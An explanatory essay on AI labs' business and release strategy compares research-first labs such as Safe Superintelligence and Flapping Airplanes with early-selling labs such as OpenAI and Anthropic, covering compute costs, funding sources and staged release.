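# Release strategy for AI labs: research first, early sales, and staged public release

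## What AI labs release and how they pay for their research

An AI lab is an organisation that researches and builds artificial intelligence models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are standalone companies. Google DeepMind belongs to a larger firm, and a few labs are non-profits or loose groups of volunteers. A frontier lab is one whose models are among the most capable of their time.

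Every AI lab must decide when to start earning money and whether to release its work in stages or all at once. These are separate decisions, since a lab can publish for years without selling anything, and in principle it can sell one thing while keeping its main work secret. People often treat them as one, perhaps because ChatGPT made OpenAI famous for both selling and releasing its work at the same time. Both decisions depend on what research costs and who pays for it.

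### Where the money goes

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A training run is the long computation that sets them. Labs call the computing power they need "compute", and most rent it from cloud companies.

The final training run, whose price newspapers tend to quote, is a small part of the cost of developing a model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went into the final runs for released models. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, artificial training data and basic research. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in January 2026, and Denain and Wu estimated that final runs made up 23% of research compute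 spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. These estimates rest on assumed chip prices and efficiency, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models. Even so, all three companies spent most of their research compute on work other than the final runs.

Serving users is the other large use of compute. A model performs a fresh computation, called inference, for every answer, so costs rise with use far more steeply than for ordinary software. OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is probably largely inference, was $2.65 billion in 2024, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. It reached $7.5 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot, while research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion, more than the company's revenue for the year. Research and development spending includes more than compute.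 Counting only chips, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put the 2025 split between research and serving at roughly even.

Staff are also expensive, though they cost less than computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that Z.ai spent 59% of its budget on research compute in the first half of 2025, 23% on staff and only 3% on inference. MiniMax spent 45% on research compute, 15% on staff and 12% on inference. The group's 2025 estimate for Anthropic, which is based on press reports and which it calls somewhat speculative, is 42% for research compute, 28% for inference, and the remainder for staff and everything else. Anthropic had far more customers to serve. A lab with no product avoids the cost of serving customers but still has to pay for experiments and salaries.

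### Where the money comes from

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs rely on their parent companies, which own very large stocks of chips and decide how much of that capacity the labs may use. Because outsiders cannot see those decisions, Epoch AI could only estimate that DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 was the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

A founder's other business can also help pay for a lab's research. The Chinese lab DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had started, and the fund paid for the lab's early research. Elon Musk's lab, SpaceXAI, draws on the rocket company SpaceX, which also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

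OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money from investors, because donations seemed unlikely to cover the compute its plans needed. Donated money and computing time still support open research groups such as EleutherAI, a collective that publishes everything it makes.

Investors are the main source of money for young labs. Neolabs are startups that researchers founded, mostly since 2023, to pursue long-term AI research with venture money. Radical Ventures, a fund that invests in such labs and so has a stake in how they are seen, counts more than 40 of them, which have raised $40 billion in three years. It says compute accounts for well over half of a typical neolab's spending. Investors have often funded labs before anyone knew what the product would be. In a history for the AI Now Institute, Merchant describes a generative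 AI boom in which companies assumed the business model would come later.

The remaining source is sales. Labs sell subscriptions to the public and charge businesses by the amount of text their models process. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 shows how much of a lab's costs sales can cover. In the first half of 2025, the company's compute and infrastructure cost twice its revenue. For the first half of 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion, a little over half of which went to compute and infrastructure. The company still had an operating loss of $693 million. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gets an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion by leaving out staff share awards and some other non-cash charges.

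Even with sales on that scale, AI labs need investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, but Tully puts its contracts for future compute at $630 billion, about 70% of which the company cannot cancel. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but that it was still far from profitable. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), the company was on course to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026.

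The sources of funding also overlap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also rent it compute, buy its models and compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three companies' online marketplaces (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). A lab that replaces investment with sales may therefore still be dealing with the same firms.

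### What a lab can release

An artifact is anything a lab makes public, such as a paper, a demonstration, a dataset, a model that people use over the internet, or the model's weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options on a six-level scale, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
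| Fully closed | Nothing they can use, though perhaps an announcement, a paper or chosen samples | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Wider access or fuller versions over a period of time | OpenAI's GPT-2, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion |
| Hosted | A chat window or web page, with the model on the developer's servers | ChatGPT, Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection through which their own software can query the model and sometimes adapt it | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
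| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

Papers and demonstrations are among the most closed forms of release, because someone who reads the Gopher paper, for example, still cannot run Gopher. They can still reduce a lab's lead. Solaiman lists a technical paper, along with training code and settings, among the components that help others rebuild a model. A lab can also release a dataset alone, as EleutherAI did with its text collection, the Pile. A system is fully open only when its data, code and weights are all public.

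The biggest change on the scale is between the fourth and fifth levels. With hosted access, including access through an API, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, can monitor how people use it and can withdraw it. Once the weights are open, anyone can download them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights on its own schedule, but someone leaked them 12 days later.

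The second level, staged release, describes a movement between states, while the other five each describe a state that a model is in. Solaiman acknowledges that GPT-2, which OpenAI first released in stages, might now count as downloadable. The scale works best as a record of how a model is released on a given day.

Who can use an artifact depends on more than how openly a lab releases it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release, meaning whether a component is available, from access, meaning whether people have what they need to use it. The paper divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (whether someone without training can operate the component) and utility (whether it does what the user needs, for instance in the user's language).

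Although its prices are now old, a comparison of four models from early 2025 shows that a model anyone can download may still be hard to use. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running even a compressed version took at least eight H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth of chips. GPT-4 was closed, but a user with an ordinary computer could send it a million tokens (fragments of words) for $10. For a student with a laptop, the closed model was more accessible. Open weights still let a university or company with its own machines alter the model and keep data in-house, which GPT-4 did not.

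### When to earn

Early commercialisation means selling products or access to models while the lab's main research goal is still far off. A research-first lab puts off products and revenue until it has solved a research problem it has set itself. The neolabs Safe Superintelligence and Flapping Airplanes have chosen this approach.

Revenue doesn't reliably show which policy a lab follows, since a lab that earns nothing may be trying hard to sell and failing. In January 2026, the news site TechCrunch proposed a better measure in *A new test for AI labs*. The test rates labs from one to five by how seriously they are trying to make money, whether or not they succeed. Level five labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already take in millions of dollars a day. Level four labs have a detailed plan for getting rich, level three labs have product ideas they are not ready to reveal, and level two labs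 have only the outline of a plan. Level one labs, where TechCrunch places Safe Superintelligence, are not currently concerned with making money.

The scale is partly a joke, its ratings are a journalist's judgement from outside the labs, and it doesn't cover what a lab releases. But it does show something that financial accounts don't, since OpenAI can lose billions and still belong at the top.

### How to release

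Writers often confuse the three terms that describe the second choice. Suppose a lab is building a model called Heron that plans and runs chemistry experiments.

Staged release means making one artifact available in steps, to more people or in fuller form each time, with a check between steps. Suppose a lab finishes a model called Heron and gives forty outside chemists hosted access in January. After reviewing how they used it, the lab opens the service to any paying customer in March, then publishes the weights in June. It could have stopped at any point before June. January to March is the pre-release window, when selected users have the model before the public does. If the lab's own chemists had been using Heron since the previous autumn, that was internal deployment, which means use by a lab's own staff and systems before or without public release.

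Iterative deployment means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and using what the lab learns from each one to prepare the next. For example, the lab releases Heron 1, a modest model, and notices that chemists accept its quantities without checking them. It then trains the stronger Heron 2 to mark doubtful quantities, and releases it in the autumn. In a staged release, by contrast, the lab uses what it learns to decide who gets the same model next.

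In a single milestone launch, a lab releases nothing until it reaches a chosen goal, then presents the result. For example, the lab may decide that Heron must first discover a new antibiotic unaided, and show outsiders no model, demonstration or paper until it does. Safe Superintelligence uses the term "straight shot" for the version in which the goal is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and the lab releases no products on the way.

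A lab can't combine iterative deployment with a single milestone launch, but it can use staged release with either. It could release each Heron model in stages, or it could wait years for the antibiotic and then give the finished model to forty chemists before anyone else.

Crossing the two choices gives four positions.

| | Releases work along the way | Releases nothing before the goal |
|---|---|---|
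| **Sells early** | Anthropic; OpenAI since 2020 | No clear case |
| **Puts off sales** | OpenAI in 2019 | Safe Superintelligence |

OpenAI appears twice because its strategy changed. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages and had no product to sell, but the following year it began charging for access to GPT-3. A lab could fit the empty cell if it earned money from consulting or a narrow tool while keeping its main system secret. DeepMind came close in 2021, when it earned its income from other companies in the group owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, and did not release Gopher. But it published papers throughout, which count as a form of release.

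Several labs don't fit the table well. EleutherAI releases work along the way and sells nothing, but it isn't delaying sales because it never planned any. DeepSeek gives away weights and sells cheap hosted access, which puts it in the top left corner, although a hedge fund paid for its early research. The distinction between selling early and selling late means little for Google DeepMind today, because Google sells its models but could pay for the research without those sales.

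## The case for research before revenue

Flapping Airplanes could probably find customers now. The brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded it with Aidan Smith in late 2025 to work on data efficiency, or how much a model learns from a given amount of data. The founders say a frontier model has to read roughly half the internet to reason at a human level, while a person needs only a tiny fraction of that. Many companies have too little data of their own to train a model well. Asher Spector sees acute demand for a solution in robotics, scientific discovery and trading, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026).

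Flapping Airplanes has postponed seeking enterprise customers and revenue. In January 2026, when it was two months old and had 11 staff, it raised $180 million at a $1.5 billion valuation and planned to spend most of the money on compute. In October it raised another $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The founders, Safe Superintelligence, and the investors who back such labs give overlapping reasons, which together form an argument with four premises: researchers' attention is scarce, customers and rivals impose deadlines, the most valuable problems have no timetable, and investors will now fund the wait for revenue.

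### Attention and deadlines

According to TBPN Digest, Smith believes that revenue forces a company to concentrate on delivering to customers, which takes energy away from basic research. In a February 2026 interview with TechCrunch, the founders said that they could not give a date for commercialisation and that signing large enterprise contracts early would distract them. They do not object to selling as such, and they have commercial backgrounds.

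The argument that contracts distract a lab from research is much stronger for a startup than for OpenAI. At Flapping Airplanes in January, a contract that occupied three people would have taken more than a quarter of the staff. Those people would have spent their time fitting existing methods to one company's data, which would have taught them little about why those methods need so much data. A company with thousands of employees can hand the same contract to a separate product team, though it still has to divide its chips between research and customers.

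Safe Superintelligence's founding statement focuses more on deadlines. In it, the company promises "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and says its business model protects safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. A product cycle is the repeated work of planning, building, launching and supporting a product. Once a lab has customers, they expect a better model every few months, and a rival's launch can quickly make the current one look dated. Researchers then get drawn into finishing the next version.

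In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, which invested in both labs, describes how this could affect what labs research. He contrasts labs that put computing scale first, and so favour gains achievable in one or two years, with labs that put research first and can take on projects of five to ten years. He worries that large companies have drawn talented people out of doctoral programmes and into work on scale, and that corporate politics favours ideas that most people already accept. These are an investor's impressions, and he gives no data on what researchers at large labs work on.

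### Problems without a timetable

A lab can't say when it will solve a problem if it doesn't know how many ideas it will have to try. Cahn proposes making many bets that each have a low chance of working. If each idea independently has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of twenty works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A lab that can pursue five ideas at a time, with each taking two years, needs eight years to get through all twenty. Such a programme is more likely than not to succeed, but it doesn't suit a customer who wants a working product next spring.

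The calculation depends heavily on the bets being independent. Flapping Airplanes is inspired by biology, and many of its bets may share the assumption that something about how brains learn will carry over to computers. If that assumption is wrong, the bets will tend to fail together, and the chance of success could be much closer to 5% than to 64%. *Taking Flight*, an announcement from Index Ventures, another investor, praises the lab's freedom to pursue radical ideas without committing to one technical path at the start. That freedom is most useful if the lab tries ideas that don't all depend on the same assumption.

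Without a timetable, it is also hard to know when to stop. After four years without a result, a sound research programme can look much like a hopeless one, and the founders of either can truthfully say they never promised a date.

### Who pays for the wait

Several large funds will now finance a programme like this on the scale that AI research needs, though few private investors would have done so until recently. Sequoia has also backed Ineffable Intelligence, a London lab founded by David Silver, formerly of DeepMind. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe its aim as a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience. Together with the two rounds for Flapping Airplanes and the billions that Safe Superintelligence has raised, this investment is good evidence that labs with nothing to sell can raise money.

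The funding is weaker evidence that the bets are good ones. GV, the venture arm of Google's parent Alphabet, co-led the first funding of Flapping Airplanes. GV's *Better Wings* points out that firms which had backed the incumbent labs also backed the newcomer, and concludes that AI still has huge wins left for new entrants. But a fund that already owns part of a leading lab can also invest as insurance. If a small team found a way to train models on far less data, the leader's advantage in data and chips would shrink, and a modest stake in the small team would make up for some of the loss. The fund could have this reason to invest even if it thought the small team would probably fail.

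GV also argues that the large labs have stagnated intellectually and that the next major advance will not come from a bigger cluster of chips. Anthropic and OpenAI improved their models quickly throughout 2026, which counts against the idea that the established approach has reached its limit. Data efficiency is still worth researching, because a lab that solved it could use the solution at any scale.

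Investors' patience is also limited. A venture fund usually has to return money to its own backers within about ten years, so a project of five to ten years can take up most of the fund's life. A lab that spends mainly on compute must also keep raising money, which means persuading investors every year or two that it is making progress. The lab still has to satisfy investors in place of customers, although investors ask for less, and less often.

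### Are radical ideas cheaper to test?

Ben Spector said in the TechCrunch interview that radical ideas cost less to test than small improvements. That would let a small lab do ambitious research even though large labs can run many more experiments.

The argument starts from the fact that researchers test an idea on a small model first, then on larger ones, and each step up costs much more than the last. A slight change to a training setting may make a small model 1% better, but many gains of that kind disappear in large models, so only an expensive run can show whether the change works. A wholly new way of adjusting a model's weights will more often fail outright on the first small run, in which case the researchers can drop it that afternoon.

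Suppose a small test costs $1,000, a large one costs $1 million, and one in five ideas that pass the small test also works in a large model.

| | Radical ideas | Small improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas tried | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of small tests | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Ideas that pass the small test | 5 | 50 |
| Cost of large tests | $5 million | $50 million |
| Ideas that work in a large model | 1 | 10 |
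| Cost per working idea | $5.1 million | $5.0 million |

Spector is right that radical ideas cost about ten times less to try than small improvements. But finding an idea that works costs almost the same for both kinds, because radical ideas seldom succeed, for the same reason that they are cheap to test. The claim therefore explains how a lab with little money can explore a wide range of ideas, but it doesn't show that exploring them is worthwhile. That requires one radical success to be worth much more than one small improvement. The founders clearly think it is, since they talk of improving data efficiency a million-fold, but the low cost of experiments is not evidence for that belief.

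Another weakness in the argument is that good ideas sometimes fail in small models. In 2020 Google researchers compared the Vision Transformer, a design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, with standard image networks. It did worse than they did when trained on about 1.3 million images and better when trained on about 300 million. In 2022 another Google team found that prompting a language model to write out its reasoning step by step brought gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Researchers who had tried either idea only at small scale would have had good reason to give it up.

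Suppose that two of the 95 radical ideas in the table that failed the small test would have worked in a large model. The lab would have missed two of its three good ideas, and its records would show only a long list of cheap failures. To find those two, it would have to run all 95 at full size for $95 million, which would eliminate the savings that made radical ideas attractive.

How serious this is for Flapping Airplanes depends on whether the dataset or the model is small. A small dataset is a fair test, because a method for learning from little data should show its advantage there, and the Vision Transformer's trouble with small datasets is the weakness the lab wants to overcome. A small model may be a less fair test. Smith suspects that data-efficient models could be larger than today's, because the brain seems to spend more computation on each word than current models do. If Smith is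 right, some of the lab's best ideas might show no benefit until the model is large. The lab could reduce this risk by testing each idea at three or four model sizes and keeping those whose results improve quickly with size, even if they start out behind. That takes more compute than a single small run, but far less than testing everything at full scale.

### The record of Safe Superintelligence

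Safe Superintelligence has followed the research-first policy for longer than Flapping Airplanes, and with much more money. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its founding statement says it has "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. The statement mentions a business model but doesn't describe it, and all the company's known funding has come from investors.

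Safe Superintelligence, a company of roughly 50 people, has raised about $8 billion in three rounds. Its *Updates* (2025) records the first, $1 billion in September 2024 from investors including Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, puts the company's valuation in that round at $5 billion. In February 2025, Nolan's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup* reported that Sutskever was seeking more than $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion. That round closed in April 2025 at $2 billion and a valuation of $32 billion. Nvidia added $5 billion in July 2026, in a deal that also gave the company access to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

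A lab without customers still has to compete for researchers. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in June 2025, and when that failed, Daniel Gross left to join Meta's superintelligence lab. Ilya Sutskever took over as chief executive and told staff and investors that the company had the compute and team it needed.

In the summer of 2026 a release seemed close. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said on a podcast in July that a model would appear in August. On 26 August *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reported that the launch might be only days away. It also repeated speculation that the model could update its own weights while reading a document, which would let it keep learning after training. No release followed, either then or after new rumours in October. FutureSearch's *What form will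 Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) reports that by 26 November 2026, 29 months after its founding, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration. It gives a 40% chance that SSI will still have released nothing by the end of 2028.

The founders said from the start that they would release nothing on the way, so the silence isn't a sign of failure. Sutskever has since acknowledged, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, that the benefit of having AI in public view might be a reason to depart from that plan. Without a release, the company can't yet serve as evidence that waiting produces better research. Its record does support the premise about money, because investors have funded more than two years of waiting and the largest investment came last. However, Globes reported, without naming a source, that some investors were thought to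 be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. Such pressure would be unsurprising after $8 billion.

### DeepMind before 2023

DeepMind is the main precedent for a research-first lab whose results outsiders can judge. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. For years afterwards, Google's parent group covered its losses, including £477 million in 2019. That year the group also wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed.

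With that support, DeepMind's researchers could choose problems that no customer had asked them to solve. Their program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. They then took up protein folding, which meant predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Their system, AlphaFold, came first in the field's international contest in 2018, but its predictions were still too rough for most laboratory work. The team rebuilt it almost from scratch, and its median score on the hardest proteins rose from below 60 out of 100 in 2018 to 87 in 2020. Hassabis and John Jumper later shared in a Nobel Prize for the work. A company that had sold the 2018 version might well have spent those two years improving and supporting it instead of rebuilding it.

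DeepMind was never entirely free of commercial work. Its staff also built systems for speech and data-centre cooling for Google, and payments from other Alphabet companies brought its first profit in 2020. It kept publishing papers, so it is a precedent for delaying sales but not for keeping research secret.

One success is also weak evidence of how often the approach works. Vicarious, a Californian startup founded in the same year as DeepMind, also modelled its work on the brain and wanted machines to learn from far fewer examples. In 2017 its researchers published a system in *Science* that could read the distorted text of online security tests after very little training. The company later moved towards robotics, and an Alphabet subsidiary bought it in 2022 for a reported $100 million. People who argue for patient research seldom mention Vicarious, although its aims were closer to those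 of Flapping Airplanes than DeepMind's were.

DeepMind's position changed in 2023. The lab had described a chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022 but held it back, as it had Gopher. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's managers saw a threat to the company's search business. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. The combined lab's most urgent job was to build models for Google's products, and the first Gemini models came out that December. The lab continued basic research but now also had to meet product launch dates.

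Google's patience ran out after nine years because its own business needed the researchers, whose research was going well at the time. A neolab with many investors is less vulnerable if one of them changes their mind, but it has no parent company with advertising profits to write off a billion pounds of debt.

### Judging progress without users

A lab without users can deceive itself about its progress. Its researchers choose their own tests of an approach on which they have staked years of their careers. Its investors want a higher valuation in the next round, so they have little reason to insist on a harder test. Customers have no such stake, so they complain or stop paying if a model doesn't do the job, and the lab finds out whether it wants to or not. The founders of Flapping Airplanes accept part of this objection to working without users. They told TechCrunch that people constantly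 learn from the real world.

DeepMind found a partial substitute in tests that outsiders controlled. In the Go match against Lee Sedol, it could not choose his moves. The organisers of the protein contest set entrants proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out but not yet published, so nobody could tune a system to the answers. Outsiders can test data efficiency in a similar way. In the BabyLM challenge, which academic researchers have run since 2023, entrants train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly the number a child encounters by the early teens, and the organisers compare the results. A lab that claimed a large advance in data efficiency could show it there without having any customers.

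The objection is more serious for Safe Superintelligence than for Flapping Airplanes. Flapping Airplanes plans to work in public and release research artifacts while it puts off revenue, so other researchers would be able to look for its mistakes. Safe Superintelligence has published nothing they could check. Its investors may have seen private results, and Nvidia's $5 billion investment could reflect impressive ones. But Nvidia also sells chips, and Globes expects the money to return to Nvidia through Safe Superintelligence's purchases.

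Outside tests still cover only the problems somebody has thought to test for. Smith doesn't know whether data-efficient models will end up smaller, cheaper to run or able to work on a customer's own machines. Suppose the lab succeeds, and a hospital can train a good model on its own two thousand scans. The hospital may find that doctors need to know when a prediction is uncertain, or that its scanners produce images unlike any in the lab's tests. A language benchmark would reveal neither problem. The lab would learn of them only when the hospital tried to use the model, and by then the lab might have spent years on a design that makes them hard to fix.

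## The case for selling products early

Supporters of early commercialisation give three reasons to sell products before the main research is finished. The first is that users supply problems, data and error reports that a lab could not easily invent. A lab that had sold the hospital an early, imperfect model would probably have heard about both problems within weeks. Sales also help pay for compute, and they show the lab which abilities customers value enough to pay for.

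A lab can get any of these benefits without the others. OpenAI collected prompts and complaints from users when it launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, so gathering them is a reason to release a model, whether or not the lab charges for it. A rich parent company can pay for compute in place of customers. The only benefit that requires selling something is the information a lab gets from customers' payments.

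### OpenAI's change of plan

OpenAI needed money for compute, so it turned first to investors and then to customers. In March 2019 it created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, controlled by the non-profit. OpenAI (2019) said it had decided to "scale much faster than we'd planned" and would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. According to OpenAI's later *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, the 2019 estimate of the cost of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) was around $10 billion. The company now expects to burn more than four times that amount in 2026, and The Information reports a forecast of another $40 billion for 2027.

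OpenAI LP could offer investors a limited return. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion, and that some people thought the limit existed in name only.

The new structure did not commit OpenAI to selling anything. The announcement described a company "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products" that hoped to work out how to make money "only once we've created safe AGI". Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising its technology. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the point of licensing some technologies was "to fund our efforts to build AGI", and that OpenAI had "the option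 but not the obligation" to license any of them. The plan to put off products until after AGI ended in June 2020, after fifteen months, when OpenAI announced its first commercial product, paid access to GPT-3. It again gave the cost of research as a reason.

### How much of the cost sales cover

OpenAI's sales still cover less than half of what it spends, while Anthropic's cover nearly all of its spending. OpenAI's figures for 2025 come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. The table's figure for OpenAI's spending in the third quarter of 2026 is its revenue plus the $13.5 billion operating loss that the Financial Times reported, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Anthropic's figures come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

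| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs that sales cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | $34 billion | 38% |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $23.5 billion | 43% |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | 109% |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |

Both companies also calculate adjusted results, which leave out some costs. On that basis, sales covered 48% of OpenAI's costs in the third quarter and about 118% of Anthropic's. Dina points out a difference in how they report revenue. When a cloud partner sells Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the sale as revenue, whereas OpenAI leaves out the partner's cut of some such sales. This difference affects total revenue more than it affects these percentages, because a company that counts the whole sale normally counts the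 partner's cut as a cost too.

Sales have to cover the cost of serving customers before they can pay for research. In 2025, OpenAI had about $5.5 billion left from sales after its cost of revenue. That was enough to cover 29% of its research and development costs, before any spending on marketing or administration. Investors paid for most of the research, even though OpenAI already had one of the best-selling AI products in the world.

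But sales also help a lab raise money. Anthropic's Nasdaq listing in November 2026 brought in a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is about ten times what Safe Superintelligence has raised in total. Anthropic could show investors that its revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, while Safe Superintelligence had only its founders and any private results to show them.

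### What users supply

OpenAI's paid GPT-3 service is a well-documented example of how product use can lead to research. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so when someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with a list of similar requests. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

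The researchers began with prompts that customers had typed into a web page for trying out the models, and took no more than 200 from any one customer so that heavy users would not dominate. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of the prompts and ranked the model's answers to others. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

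OpenAI had already tried the method on summaries in 2020, and its customers now supplied a realistic sample of what people wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of their requests. Public research datasets of the time concentrated on classifying texts and answering factual questions, which together made up only about 18% of customers' requests. When the team trained GPT-3 on two of those public datasets instead, the contractors preferred the version trained on customers' prompts almost four times out of five. The test prompts also came from customers, which favoured that version, but a lab that wanted to know how well it served those customers would have chosen the same test. OpenAI used a similar method to build ChatGPT later that year.

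### What people will pay for

Payment is better evidence of a tool's value than heavy use, because people try free tools out of curiosity. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes, runs and corrects software on a programmer's instructions, as a preview in February 2025. By November its sales had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, which gave Anthropic strong evidence that programmers would pay for a model that could finish a long task.

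OpenAI got a less welcome signal from its customers a year later. When it released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was very intelligent but acknowledged that much work remained to make it easier to use and work with. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of spending on API access, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 over the same period after its release, and that people familiar with the company blamed the cool reception for part of its slow growth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that the company's performance for the quarter was nearly 20% below its own projections. A lab that judged GPT-6.2 only by tests of intelligence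 could have considered it a clear success.

A lab can see from its revenue that something is going right or wrong without being able to see the cause. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose by nearly 50%, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. Because those changes came together, the total could not show how much of the growth came from the new models and how much from the lower prices. To separate these effects, a lab has to look at what customers do with each model and why they leave.

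### Why a safety company sells frontier models

Anthropic needs a further justification, because it describes AI as potentially very dangerous and sells some of the most capable models available. *Core Views on AI Safety*, which the company published in March 2023, argues that some of the worst safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers who study small or old models could therefore miss the most important problems. Large models are expensive, and Anthropic's leaders have presented sales as a way to pay for them and to gain influence over the rest of the industry.

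Anthropic wrote more about research than about products in its 2023 document. It described its work up to then as "a steady stream of safety-oriented research" and said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety studies. It began to release Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In March 2024, it launched Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed its rivals on most common tests. Critics and employees disagree about whether Anthropic ever committed to not pushing the frontier forward, but by 2024 it was selling models at the frontier.

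The argument from access to large models is the stronger of the two, since nobody can study how a frontier model behaves without access to one. But Anthropic doesn't have to own the model, and outside researchers can do some of this work on hosted models. The claim about influence is harder to check. Rival labs did adopt safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but Dubach observes in *Two Anthropics* that they all faced the same pressure from regulators, which could also explain the similarity.

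### Thinking Machines and Tinker

Thinking Machines Lab started selling a product before it released its own model, Inkling. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded the company in February 2025. That October it launched Tinker, a service that lets customers train other companies' open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

A Tinker customer writes the training procedure on an ordinary computer, choosing the data, the goal and the order of steps. The procedure calls a few basic commands that calculate how the weights should change based on examples, apply the change, generate text with the current model, and save the result. Tinker runs each command on large clusters of chips and handles the difficult engineering of dividing a model among many machines and recovering when one fails.

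To keep this affordable, Tinker uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A typical block of weights might be a table of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA represents the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 32 and the other of 32 by 4,096, which together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Because the original weights are the same for everyone, several customers can share one copy of the model and the chips it runs on.

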